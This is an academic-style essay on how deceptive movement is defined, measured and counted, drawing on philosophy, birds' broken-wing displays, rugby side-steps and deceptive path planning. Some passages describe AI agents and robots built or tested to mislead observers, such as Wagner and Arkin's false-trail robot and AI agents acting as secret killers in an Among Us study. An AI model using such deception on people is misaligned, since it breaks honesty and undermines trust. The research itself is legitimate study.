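# How to Define and Count Deception When Agents Act by Moving

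## What must be settled before a movement can be called deceptive

Deceptive movement gives an observer a wrong idea, or no clear idea, of what the mover is about to do. Animals, athletes, robots and simulated agents all produce it. Biologists, sport scientists, roboticists and computer scientists have studied it under different definitions, so a count of deceptions from one field may include movements that researchers in another would leave out.

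A woman wants to leave a hall by one of two doors in the far wall. She starts midway between them, bends towards the left door for the first half of the walk, then turns and leaves by the right one. A guard at the far wall, who wants to meet her at the door, has taken three steps to the left by the time she turns. She is the actor, the agent whose movement may be deceptive, and he is the observer, the agent whom it may mislead. If she never meant to use the left door, that door was a decoy goal, a place she only appeared to be heading for. But she could have taken the same path because she changed her mind halfway, was avoiding a wet patch, or has a habit of walking in curves.

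### What a sentence has and a movement lacks

If she had called out "I'm taking the left door", her words would have expressed a proposition that the guard could check, and her exit by the right door would have made it false. The words would also have had a definite start and end. Their meaning would have rested on a convention that she and the guard share, so he would not have had to guess it.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the usual philosophical definition of lying, in which a liar makes a statement to another person that she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie does not need to be believed, so anyone who knows what the speaker said, believed and intended can tell whether she lied without knowing what the hearer thought.

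A bend to the left is a different sort of sign. The encyclopedia entry separates conventional signs, such as the word on a restroom door, from natural ones, such as the sight of women going in and out. The guard reads the bend as pointing to the left door because people mostly walk towards the place they are going, and nobody ever agreed that it should mean that. (Some gestures do have agreed meanings. A person can lie with a nod.)

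It is also hard to say where the deceptive part of a path begins and ends. Panten, Loffing and colleagues (2019) observe in *Extending Research on Deception in Sport* that the false and genuine parts of a movement sometimes follow one another and sometimes occur at the same time. Even in the hall, where the bend comes before the turn, every step to the left also brings the actor nearer to the wall with both doors, so it is hard to identify a step that only misleads.

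### The traditional definition, taken apart

Deceiving, unlike lying, needs no statement. Kant's example was a person who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In the philosopher James Mahon's 2007 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a refinement of the traditional one, to deceive is to "intentionally cause another person to have or continue to have a false belief". The deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false, and must bring about the evidence on which the other person relies. That last condition excludes drugging the guard so that he favours the left door. It suits movement, since a path is evidence that the actor produces with her own body, and Panten and colleagues apply the core of the definition to sport. Applied to the hall, though, the definition raises several separate questions, which researchers answer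 differently.

One question is whether the observer must actually be fooled. "Deceive" is a success verb, so if the guard sees through the bend in the actor's path and waits on the right, the actor has only tried to deceive him. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) instead counts an action as deceptive if the actor intends it to be, even when it fools nobody. A definition that requires success also requires evidence of what the observer believed, and the guard's steps are imperfect evidence. A guard who takes three steps toward the left door may be certain the actor is going there or may only be guessing.

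Even if the guard was wrong, the bend in her path may not have caused his error. Perhaps she had used the left door every day that week, and he would have gone left whatever she did. To test for a cause, we compare what he believed with what he would have believed had she walked straight to the right door. Mahon's phrase "continue to have" means that prolonging a false belief can also count as deception. If the guard expected the left door from the start, and a straight walk would have corrected him in time, then the bend deceived him by preventing that correction.

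Under the traditional definition, an actor can deceive without gaining anything. *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines a signal as deceptive when it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. By that definition, the actor has not deceived a guard who wrongly believes the actor is heading for the left door but does not move, and a single walk could hardly show that the effect was systematic. Research on deceptive path planning, the design of routes that conceal their destination, has mostly not allowed for a change in the observer's actions. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) describes the earlier methods as assuming a passive observer, who cannot interfere with the actor's surroundings by, for example, blocking a door.

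The most disputed point is whether deception requires intent. Mahon requires it, and so do Raffan and colleagues, who class a penalty-taker's loss of balance that happens to fool the goalkeeper as an "honest mistake". *AI Deception* omits intent from its definition so that researchers can detect deception without presupposing mental states. Direct evidence of intent is rare. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected an unusual amount of it by placing AI agents in a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*, a game in which a few players secretly eliminate the rest. They had the secret killers write a private line stating the intent behind their actions, though these self-reports could be inaccurate.

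Answering the causal question by comparing the bend with a straight walk assumes that an honest walk would have been straight. If this woman always curves left when she crosses a room, the curve is no evidence that her path had anything to do with the guard.

### Deceit and disguise

The bend gave the guard false information. She could instead have hidden the truth by walking down the middle of the hall and turning right at the last step. *Deceit* is movement that conveys something false about what the actor will do, while *disguise* is movement that only hides or delays true information. *How to Trick Your Opponent* (Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt, 2017) gives a sporting example of each. A basketball player who looks left while passing right is using deceit, and a volleyball attacker who conceals for as long as possible whether they will smash or lob is using disguise.

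Researchers' definitions of deception and disguise have changed over time. In 2006 the sport scientist Robin Jackson and colleagues used "deception" only for false information and treated disguise as separate. In 2019 Jackson and Rouwen Cañal-Bruland made deception a subset of disguise. Raffan and colleagues, who trace this history, then made deception the broader term, covering both deceit and disguise. One study may therefore count a last-step turn to the right as deception while another does not, even if both agree on what the actor did.

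The underlying distinction dates back at least to 1982, when Barton Whaley, a student of military deception, published an influential version based on examples from war and conjuring. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises his scheme, in which every deception both hides what is real (dissimulation) and shows what is false (simulation). The three forms of hiding are masking, repackaging and dazzling, and the three forms of showing are mimicking, inventing and decoying. Pairing one from each group gives nine types, and Whaley held that these cover every deception. The National Research Council noted that it remained to be seen whether independent judges would sort the same examples into the same types.

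Roboticists have applied the scheme to motion. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) match decoying to a path that exaggerates towards the wrong goal, masking to a path that keeps both goals open, and dazzling, which hides the truth by confusing the observer, to a path that swings between the two. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) say the field has settled on two practical strategies, exaggeration and ambiguity. For Whaley, every deception both hides and shows. The bend in the hall fits this view well, because by showing the left door it also hides the right one. Researchers on movement tend instead to use hiding and showing as labels for different paths.

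Anyone counting deceptive movements must first decide whether disguise is deception, because the choice can add a large number of movements to the count or remove them. A guard who watches the actor come down the middle of the hall may form no false belief. He doesn't know where the actor is going, so he reacts late. Some philosophers call this negative deception, because the actor has prevented the observer from acquiring a true belief. Mahon argues that it keeps a person in ignorance, which is different from being mistaken. The definition that Dragan and colleagues adopt has the same difficulty, because it requires the observer to end up believing falsely that the robot is heading somewhere other than its real goal. They include perfectly ambiguous paths among the deceptive ones, although a path that leaves the observer at even odds does not strictly produce that belief.

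### From a path to a score

To compare movements, researchers record each one as a *trajectory*, which lists where the actor was at each moment. Dragan and colleagues store a trajectory as a fixed number of positions equally spaced in time. A camera above the hall could record the woman's walk in the same way.

The *honest baseline* is how the same actor moves in the same situation when she has no one to mislead. Path-planning researchers often assume this baseline. Fang and colleagues characterise deceptive paths by their deviation from an optimal path, such as the shortest, and suppose that the observer expects the optimal one. Sport scientists can record the baseline instead. Warren-Westgate, Jackson and Hiley (2024), in *The kinematics of false intent conveyed by deceptive sidestep actions*, had the same six rugby players perform both genuine and deceptive side-steps. The two methods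 give different results for someone who habitually walks in curves, because her usual path deviates from the shortest one but matches her own baseline. Even a recorded baseline may include some concealment. Ramsey, Dicks and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise*, think disguise is probably present throughout the typical actions of expert athletes, in which case their "honest" movements already conceal something.

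An *observer model* is a formula or program that gives what an observer would infer from the movement so far. It stands in for the guard, whose beliefs nobody can see. A common kind assumes that actors move efficiently and gives each possible goal a probability based on how well the path fits it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that predicts the goal from only the first part of each path, then learns from the complete path and the true goal. A bend to the left that misleads this observer at first can stop misleading it as it learns. A statement about how deceptive a path is always depends on an observer, even if the researcher has not named one.

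A *deception score* is a number for how misleading a movement is by some measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer model gives the left door, which is the wrong one, these probabilities at ten equally spaced moments of the walk: 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.03. One reasonable score is the peak, 0.80, which measures how sure the observer ever became of the wrong door. Another is the average, about 0.52, which measures how strongly he favored it over the whole walk. A third is the share of moments at which the left door was the likelier one, six in ten, which measures how long he favored it.

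A *cut-off* is the score above which a researcher labels a movement deceptive. With a cut-off of 0.7, the walk is deceptive if judged by its peak score but not if judged by its average. Some definitions have a cut-off built in. Cao and colleagues cite a rule from earlier path-planning research under which an action is deceptive if the real goal does not dominate the others in probability. Read literally, the rule counts a tie as deceptive, so it covers disguise as well as deceit.

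### Defining, measuring and counting

Three tasks are easily confused: defining what deception is, measuring how much of it a movement has, and counting how many cases occurred. We can have a good definition without a measure, as the three scores for one walk illustrate, and a good measure without a way to count cases. Panten and colleagues warn that sorting movements into deceptive and non-deceptive may oversimplify them. Raffan and colleagues ask which observers would be the reference point, and where the cut-off would lie, if an action counted as disguised because it was hard to read. They see no good answer, and so argue for relying on the actor's intent. Intent may determine whether a movement qualifies, but not what counts as a single movement.

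Research on AI agents has had to face that problem. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that use tools, judges the complete record of a task and explains each judgement by specific misleading events, so a record with three misleading events still counts as one deceptive record. Ahn and colleagues label both single deceptive acts, which they call atoms, and sequences of atoms that carry out a larger deception, which they call arcs. An agent that stalks a victim, strikes when no one is watching and then runs from the scene has performed three atoms, which could all belong to one arc.

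Suppose the woman crosses the hall ten times, always bending left and leaving by the right door. Two analysts watch the recordings and agree that a crossing is deceptive if the bend makes the observer believe she is heading for the left door. They also agree on the observer model and on using the peak as the score. The ten peaks, again invented, are 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.80, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96. The first analyst takes "believe" to mean "think more likely than not", sets the cut-off at 0.5 and reports ten deceptions. The second takes it to mean near certainty, sets the cut-off at 0.9 and reports two.

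The count also depends on the honest baseline. If her ordinary walks to the right door, with no guard in the hall, sometimes reach 0.60 because she is unsteady, the first analyst has probably been counting unsteadiness as deception, and raising the cut-off to 0.60 reduces the count to seven. The second analyst's count of two can also rise if each swing is counted separately. If she swung left, came back to the middle and swung left again in the crossing that scored 0.96, passing 0.9 both times, the total becomes three.

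So the same ten walks yield ten, seven, three or two deceptions under the same definition, with no counting errors. A threshold sweep, which repeats the labelling at many cut-offs and reports every result, would reveal the first two differences but not the third, which comes from the choice between crossings and swings.

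## Misleading signals in a bird's broken-wing display and a robot's false trail

Unlike the woman in the hall, a bird cannot say afterwards whether it meant to mislead, and biologists have developed definitions of deception that do not require intent.

In the broken-wing display, a well-known example of deception by movement, a parent bird responds to a predator approaching on the ground by dragging a spread wing or tail and fluttering slowly away from the nest, as though hurt. The predator follows what looks like an easy catch, and the bird flies off once the predator is well away from the eggs or chicks. In *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, de Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022) gathered reports of the display in 285 species from 52 families, spread so widely over the family tree of birds that it probably evolved several times. They compared each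 species with a close relative for which they had found no report of the display. Displaying species tended to have little cover around their nests and short incubation periods, which are typical of birds that lose many nests to predators. Since the display seems to have evolved repeatedly where nests are most at risk, it probably benefits the birds that perform it, though some of the relatives may also perform it unseen.

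### What the display does for a nest

Gómez-Serrano and López-López (2016), in *Deceiving predators*, looked for that benefit in the Kentish plover, a small shorebird, on three beaches in eastern Spain. A researcher played the predator by walking straight at a nest from 150 metres away and standing beside it for two minutes. They scored each parent from 0 to 6 for the riskiest thing it did. An absent bird scored 0, and one that watched from a distance scored 2. Alarm calls scored 3 or 4. Moving displays within ten metres, such as a broken-wing run or pretending to sit on eggs where there were none, scored 5. A bird that lay on the ground beating or shuffling its wings scored 6.

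Among 225 nests, those with bolder females survived longer. Researchers approached the nests repeatedly, so they could summarise a female's scores in several ways, as with the guard's ten probabilities. They tried her highest score, the share of her scores above 2, and her average. The highest score predicted daily survival best, followed closely by the share above 2, and the average did worse.

The scale ranks birds by effort and danger, not by how misleading they are, so the results are weaker evidence about deception than they may seem. The researchers treated scores above 2 as active distraction, which includes alarm calls, and these need not convey anything false. The 74% of cases in which they report active distraction by at least one parent is therefore not a count of deceptions. Only about 12% of females and 1% of males performed the most extreme displays.

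The study also did not test whether real predators followed the birds. The main nest predators on these beaches were gulls and mammals, especially hedgehogs. Plovers seldom use distraction displays against other birds, and hedgehogs feed mostly at night, so bold females may have kept their eggs alive partly by being better parents in other ways.

The displays also vary in kind. A plover leaving its nest usually begins by running off in a crouch, which counts as disguise because it makes the bird harder to notice. Any fluttering that follows is deceit. Gómez-Serrano told The Scientist that a plover may start with calls, then pretend to incubate, or run hunched over with its tail folded down to resemble a mouse.

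### Cues, signals and what they mean

In *Animal Signals* (2003), the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper distinguish signals from cues. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use to guide its actions. The carbon dioxide in human breath is a cue for mosquitoes, which use it to find people, but breathing out did not evolve to attract them. A signal is an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of this effect, and works because the observer's response has also evolved.

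An injured bird's dragging wing is a cue, because the bird gains nothing by showing it, while a fox that chases such birds eats better. The broken-wing display is a signal that copies this cue, and it works because predators already respond to real injuries. The woman's bend towards the left door copies a cue in the same way.

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki give conditions for deception in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). The observer registers a signal from the actor and responds in a way that benefits the actor. The response would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, but X is false. A healthy plover that drags its wing and gets a fox to chase it meets these conditions. Applying them doesn't require knowing what the plover wanted or what the fox believed, but it does require specifying what a dragging wing means.

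### Misinformation in bits

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaces that question with one about probabilities. He measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world. For each state, the measure is

log2 [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ]

which compares the state's probability after the signal with its probability before. A gain of one bit means that the probability has doubled, a loss of one bit means that it has halved, and zero means that the signal made no difference to it.

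Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote the definition of deception from the 2010 edition of Skyrms's book. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if it is sent systematically and "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

Suppose a fox assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bird being injured. The bird is healthy, but it drags a wing, and the fox's probability rises to 0.6. For the false state, "injured", the measure is log2(0.6/0.1), or +2.58 bits. The probability of the true state, "healthy", falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which gives log2(0.4/0.9), or −1.17 bits. The display has misinformed the fox by either test. If healthy parents regularly lead foxes away like this, and the foxes miss a meal of eggs, the display is also deception.

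Bits measure proportional change, which matters when choosing a cut-off. A rise in the probability of "injured" from 0.01 to 0.06 also gives +2.58 bits, but the fox would still be 94% sure that the bird was healthy. The figure for the true state is more informative here, since "healthy" loses only 0.07 bits.

### Better informed, yet misinformed

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the actor, but they think he defines both "misleading" and "benefits" too broadly.

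A player is looking for a ball hidden under one of three cups. The player turns over the third cup, finds it empty, and raises the probability of each of the others from a third to a half. By Skyrms's wording, the player has received misinformation because the probability of a wrong cup has gone up, even though the player has only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis would instead call a signal misleading if it makes the observer's probabilities less accurate as a whole.

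With only two states, the problem cannot arise, because the false state can become more likely only if the true one becomes less likely. The problem does arise if the fox distinguishes three kinds of bird: injured (probability 0.1), healthy with a nest nearby (0.3) and healthy without a nest (0.6). Suppose the fox has learned that healthy birds without nests never drag a wing and that all the others do. A dragging wing then rules out healthy birds without nests, which raises "injured" to 0.25 and "healthy with a nest" to 0.75, a gain of 1.32 bits each. Under Skyrms's definition this is misinformation, because the false state, "injured", became more likely. Under Fallis and Lewis's test the fox is better informed, and it might do well to ignore the bird and search the ground for the nest.

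Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Once males have adapted to this danger, a flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion, so it no longer makes the male's probabilities less accurate. Fallis and Lewis accepted that, with their correction, the flash was then sneaky but not deceptive, although biologists treat such mimicry as a standard case of deception. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they later proposed a different account of what a signal conveys, under which the mimic does mislead the male.

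Fallis and Lewis also object to the baseline Skyrms uses to measure benefit. Skyrms compares the actor's payoff with what she would have received had the observer known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the actor 4 rather than the 0 she would get if the observer knew the truth, but a signal that misleads nobody would have earned her 12. Sending the misleading signal therefore looks like a mistake that selection would remove. A plover surely does better by displaying than it would if the fox knew where the eggs were, but whether it does better than by sitting still is the question that bears on why the display evolved.

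They also drop the requirement that deception leave the observer worse off. That requirement would exclude white lies told for the hearer's own good, and it doesn't help explain why anyone sends misleading signals. Searcy and Nowicki omit it too, and Skyrms himself thought it mattered little.

Martínez raises a broader difficulty for Skyrms's theory in *Deception as Cooperation*. He treats the actor and observer as jointly managing a communication channel, and describes perfectly cooperative arrangements that count as deceptive under that theory even though neither side exploits the other.

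### How deception depends on honesty

If every healthy bird dragged a wing, a fox would learn nothing from the movement. Suppose the fox meets 1,000 birds, of which 100 are injured, and all the injured ones drag a wing. If 67 of the 900 healthy birds also do so, a bird with a dragging wing has a 0.6 chance of being injured, as in the first example. If 450 of them do, the chance falls to 0.18. If all 900 do, it is 0.1, the same as before the fox saw the wing, and Skyrms's measure gives zero bits.

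Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, based a definition on this dependence in 2011. Some uses of a signal help keep observers responding to it. He defined the deceptive uses as those that would undermine the response if they became more common. Real injuries keep the response worthwhile for the fox, because it catches and eats the injured birds.

Fallis and Lewis reply that deception need not stop a signal from working. They imagine a species in which some females live on land and others are amphibious. A male does best to meet a land-dwelling female on dry land and an amphibious one in the water, either of which is worth 10 to him. Meeting either kind on the beach is worth 8, and both kinds of female prefer the beach. Most land-dwelling females send one signal and most amphibious females send another, but a minority of each send the other kind's signal. When an amphibious female sends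 the land-dwellers' usual signal, she misleads the male, and he takes her to the beach. Even if every amphibious female did this, the beach would remain his best choice, so the signal would keep working.

The reply shows that a signal can keep working while its deceptive use spreads, but not that the use would stay deceptive. If every amphibious female sent the land-dwellers' signal, it would make "amphibious" more likely than before, and by Fallis and Lewis's own test it would no longer mislead. Godfrey-Smith's definition may be wrong in detail, but a signal still seems to mislead only if most of its uses, or enough of them, are honest.

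Fallis and Lewis also find that Godfrey-Smith's definition would classify an honest use of a signal as deceptive. An amphibious female who sends the signal typical of her own kind informs the male correctly. But if nearly all amphibious females did so, he would start taking the senders to the water and stop responding as he had before.

### A robot that leaves a false trail

Signalling definitions suit both birds and robots because they don't require deception to be conscious or intentional. For this reason, Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* adopts a 1988 definition by the psychologists Charles Bond and Michael Robinson, which describes deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator and also covers camouflage. Wagner and Arkin drew five steps from it: the actor selects a false communication and transmits it, and the observer receives it, interprets it and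 is influenced by it when choosing an action.

Wagner and Arkin's running example was a valuable robot that must hide because enemy soldiers are attacking its military base and may overrun it. They set two conditions for when such a robot should deceive. The robot's outcome must depend on what the observer does, since otherwise it has nothing to gain. The two must also have conflicting interests, since otherwise the truth would serve the robot just as well. They scored both conditions. Dependence had to exceed 0.49, and correspondence of interests, which was −1 in a purely competitive game, had to be below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma met both conditions. The purely competitive game did too, but its dependence score was only 0.5, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have ruled out deceiving a pure opponent. In 1,000 games with random payoffs, 19.1% met both conditions, and simulated agents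 that deceived in those games earned significantly more than agents that never did.

Knowing the seeker's sensors helped the hider in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with three corridors. The hider could plant false heat, sound or tracks, and the seeker might or might not have the sensors to detect them. The hider evaded the seeker 78% of the time when it knew nothing about those sensors and 95% when it knew all about them. A seeker that guessed at random would have missed the hider about 67% of the time.

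Wagner and Arkin then tried the idea on small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot usually knocked some over on its way to hide. In a learning phase, hider and seeker each drove to every place ten times and recorded which markers fell. To deceive, the hider set off towards one place, knocked over the markers that would indicate it, then changed course and hid elsewhere. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and went to the place they indicated.

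Skyrms's measure fits this set-up well. Each place starts with a probability of one third. If only the red marker has fallen, the learned frequencies give the centre a probability of 0.94, the left 0.06 and the right 0. When the hider is on the left, the false state (the centre) gains about 1.5 bits and the true one loses about 2.5. When the hider is on the right, the true state loses infinitely many bits, because its probability drops to 0. This infinite deception score is hard to take seriously because the learned frequencies come from ten practice drives.

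The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. Guessing alone would produce at least 15 misses about three times in ten, so the total is poor evidence that the trail worked. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the intended trail are better evidence. The seeker went wrong in all of them, and guessing would produce 13 straight misses about once in 200 attempts. In the other seven trials, the hider knocked over the wrong markers or none. The seeker chose correctly in five of these, and in three of those five the hider had accidentally marked its true hiding place.

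There were therefore 20 deceptions if attempts count, 15 if the seeker must have gone wrong, and 13 if the intended false trail must also have been present. Bond and Robinson's wording favours counting false communications, which would exclude trials where the seeker went wrong after seeing an accurate trail or no trail.

### The same idea applied to AI

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* takes its definition of deception, which leaves out intent, from this tradition. The definition requires that the actor benefit, at least potentially, and that the observer's action be a rational response to its belief. It does not require that the observer lose anything. The survey also describes sustained deception, in which a series of signals keeps the observer's beliefs away from the truth to the actor's advantage. Such a series resembles a path more than a single flash or call does.

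One of the definition's formal conditions requires the observer's belief to differ from the *actor's* belief, but the observer's belief may still be true. A program that is wrong about the world could therefore deceive someone into believing the truth. The condition is easy to apply to Wagner and Arkin's hider, because its software records where it is going to hide. For a plover, or a program whose beliefs nobody knows how to read, the condition brings back some of the assumptions about mental life that the definition was meant to avoid.

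The survey's tests for telling strategy from accident are more useful for movement. A deceptive signal should become more likely as it benefits the actor more, it should recur in similar situations, and interventions should show that it changes what the observer believes and does. The plover study found evidence of recurrence but did not intervene on the display. With the robots, experimenters could easily remove the markers on some trials and check whether the seeker still errs as often.

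### From markers to paths

Wagner and Arkin's experiment suits signalling theory because the robot's continuous movement leaves a simple trace of three markers, each either up or down. Without the markers, a seeker would have to judge the movement itself.

Suppose the far wall of the hall were open along all of its ten metres, so that the woman could leave at any point. The guard's expectations would then form a probability density, an amount of probability per metre. Skyrms's ratio can still be calculated, since the units cancel when one density is divided by another, but his test would count almost any informative walk as misinformation. Before the woman moves, the guard has no idea where she will leave, so the density is 0.1 everywhere. She then walks honestly towards the 7-metre mark, and his expectations form a bell curve centred there, with a standard deviation of one metre. The density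 at 7 metres rises to 0.40, a gain of 2.0 bits. At 7.5 metres, where she is not going, it rises to 0.35, a gain of 1.8 bits. As with the three cups, but now with infinitely many possible states, a false state has become more likely, so the test counts her honest walk as misinformation.

Looking only at the true exit avoids that result. But suppose she bends to the left, and the guard now expects her around the 6-metre mark, with a standard deviation of half a metre. The density at 7 metres is about 0.11, which is 0.1 bits more than when he knew nothing. She has therefore not misled him relative to his earlier ignorance, but he is 1.9 bits worse off than after the honest walk, and he is waiting a metre from where she will leave. Skyrms compares the observer's probabilities with those before the signal. For movement, the honest walk often seems the better baseline.

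Measuring deception also requires deciding which stretch of movement counts as the signal. In the original example of a hall with two doors, which used invented numbers, the guard's probability for the wrong door started at 0.50, peaked at 0.80 and ended at 0.03. If the signal is the walk up to the peak, the wrong door gains 0.68 bits. If it is the whole walk, the wrong door loses 4.06 bits, and the actor has informed the guard very well. The measure provides no basis for choosing between them, because the bits for successive stretches add up. Wagner and Arkin point out that a false communication can help the actor only if it comes before the observer acts, which suggests ending the signal when the observer acts. That works for a seeker who picks a corridor once, but not for a guard who drifts left one step at a time, because the guard has no single moment of action. In a rugby side-step,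 honest and deceptive body signals can also overlap.

Finally, a single movement cannot show a systematic benefit. On the Spanish beaches, a kestrel once caught a plover performing a distraction display. The display failed, but signalling theorists could still class it as deceptive because displays of that type usually benefit the bird. Evolution has made the type fairly easy to recognise in the plover's case, but the woman's walk could be grouped with all her walks, with her walks past a guard, or with everyone's bends to the left, and the average benefit might differ between these groups.

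## The rugby side-step, measured in the attacker and in the defender

A rugby attacker can repeat a misleading run on request, so researchers can record many runs of the same type and measure how defenders respond to each, instead of judging deception from a single walk across a hall. In a side-step, the attacker (the actor) runs at the defender (the observer), seems to veer to one side, then pushes off the outside foot and runs past the defender on the other side. A side-step is a *feint*, in which the actor starts one action and breaks it off to gain an advantage for a different one.

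### What the attacker exaggerates and holds back

In *Balancing deceit and disguise* (2010), Brault and three colleagues compared side-steps with honest runs by eight French players in one-on-one duels. During a side-step, the attackers planted the outside foot wider and turned the head and upper trunk further about the vertical axis (a rotation called *yaw*) than in an honest run. They moved their centre of mass, the average position of the body's mass, less far to the side and turned the lower trunk less.

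An attacker can turn the head left and back again with almost no effort. But only a push against the ground can change the direction of the centre of mass, and the faster it is moving left, the harder the push needed to send it right. An attacker who let it travel a long way left would look convincing but might not get back in time to get past the defender on the right.

In *Detecting Deception in Movement*, Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012) borrow terms from evolutionary biology, calling the exaggerated movements of the head, upper trunk and foot deceptive signals and the displacement of the centre of mass an honest signal. The exaggeration is deceit, while limiting the displacement of the centre of mass is closer to disguise.

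### Replays that stop early

Brault and colleagues used *temporal occlusion* to study how defenders judge these movements. The observer watches an action until the display goes blank at a chosen moment, then says what will happen next. By stopping the same action at several moments, researchers can trace how judgements change as the observer sees more of it.

Eight French league players wore reflective markers while attacking and defending in real duels, and cameras recorded their movements in three dimensions. The researchers used 12 of the recorded runs, eight side-steps and four non-deceptive changes of direction, to animate a virtual attacker with no facial expressions or eye movements. Fourteen professional players and 14 students who had never played rugby watched the attacker through a headset. Each run stopped when the attacker's foot landed before the turn, or 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds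 later, and the observer pressed a button for left or right. Each observer gave 240 answers.

The professionals judged 96.8% of the honest runs correctly at the first stop, and the novices reached the same figure 100 milliseconds later. On the deceptive runs at 100 milliseconds, the professionals were right 81.8% of the time (458 of 560 answers) and the novices 24.5% (137 of 560).

### Worse than guessing

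An observer who learns nothing from a run can only guess between two answers, and will be right about half the time. Accuracy near 50% therefore suggests that the observer lacks information, which is what disguise would cause. An observer who is wrong three times in four must be drawing the wrong conclusion from something in the run, so accuracy well below 50% shows that the run misled the observer. The novices' average at 100 milliseconds was nearly nine standard errors below 50%, so chance cannot explain it.

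Like the signalling definitions, this test needs no evidence of intent, but it requires a fair baseline of 50%. Brault and colleagues balanced left and right, but two-thirds of their runs were side-steps, so an observer who noticed this could have scored well by always answering opposite to the apparent direction. The professionals' near-perfect score on honest runs suggests that they did not use this strategy.

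A group can also score 50% without anybody guessing. If four of the eight side-steps fooled everyone and the other four fooled no one, the average would be 50%. A group whose accuracy rises from 24% towards 100% must also pass through 50%, when some observers still expect the false direction and others already expect the true one.

Confidence ratings can help separate these cases. Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006), in *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, showed 14 skilled players and 14 novices videos of players changing direction, with and without a feint. The feints fooled the novices, but the skilled players judged both types of run equally well. Both groups were more confident when the run contained a feint, so the novices were more confident on the runs they judged worse. This is hard to explain by a lack of information alone.

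A score on deceptive runs also leaves out how the same observers did on honest ones. Warren-West and Jackson (2020), in *Seeing the Bigger Picture*, combined the two using signal detection analysis. They called a correct answer on an honest run a hit (H) and a wrong answer on a deceptive run a false alarm (F), since in both cases the observer has taken the run at face value. They then calculated

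d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well observers tell honest runs from deceptive ones, and it is zero if they cannot. The second, c, measures bias, and it becomes negative when observers tend to take every run at face value.

We can apply this to the novices in the virtual-reality study by treating their average as if it came from one person. At 100 milliseconds, H was 0.968 and F was 0.755, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −1.3. The novices could partly tell the two types of run apart, since they took honest runs at face value more often than deceptive ones. But they were so biased toward taking runs at face value that they still misjudged most of the side-steps. A researcher who looked only at d′ would see some skill and could miss the deception.

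### Tau and what the defender might be watching

Brault and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the attacker's movement the observers were using. Their candidate was *tau*, the size of a gap divided by the rate at which it is closing:

τ = x / ẋ

where x is the gap and ẋ is its rate of change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker's centre of mass is 6 cm short of the furthest point it will reach on the left, and is moving towards that point at 30 cm per second. The size of tau is 0.2 seconds, which is how long the gap will take to close if the speed stays the same. Earlier researchers had found that people can use tau to time the catching or striking of a moving object.

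The researchers calculated tau for the centre of mass, head, upper trunk and outside foot. In each case, the gap ended where that part of the body turned back. They then fitted S-shaped curves relating tau to the observers' accuracy and compared the R² values, the share of the variation in accuracy that each curve accounts for. For the centre of mass, R² was 0.74 in the professionals and 0.51 in the novices; for the upper trunk, it was 0.54 and 0.67. Taken separately, the size of the gap and its speed accounted for almost none of the variation in accuracy, except for the turning speed of the upper trunk in the novices (R² = 0.41).

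From the same curves, the researchers estimated that the professionals' accuracy passed 50% 183 milliseconds before the centre of mass turned back, and the novices' only 17 milliseconds before. They concluded that experts pick up the honest signal early, while novices follow the deceptive ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the fits support. The outside foot is a deceptive signal, yet its tau fitted the professionals' answers slightly better (0.51) than the novices' (0.44). Tau for every part of the body shrinks as the turn approaches, while accuracy on side-steps rises, so the two would be related even if observers were watching something else. The researchers also knew from the finished recording where each part of the body would turn back, which a defender watching the run does not know.

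### When the defender becomes misled

Warren-West and Jackson raise another objection, based on the below-chance test. Accuracy on the side-steps was rising throughout the period that Brault and colleagues analysed, so the observers had already been misled when it began. The information they used in that period helped them recover from the feint, but it may not have been what misled them.

To include the earlier part, Warren-West and Jackson stopped videos at eight moments, 100 milliseconds apart, and tested 15 skilled and 15 recreational players. Accuracy on side-steps fell until about the footfall that starts the false turn, then rose. That footfall is roughly where the virtual-reality replays had first stopped. While accuracy was falling, both groups became more inclined to judge runs as genuine, but the skilled players were still somewhat better at telling the runs apart, with a d′ of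 0.98 against 0.60 for the recreational players. As accuracy recovered, the skilled players remained ahead, with a d′ of 2.15 against 1.74.

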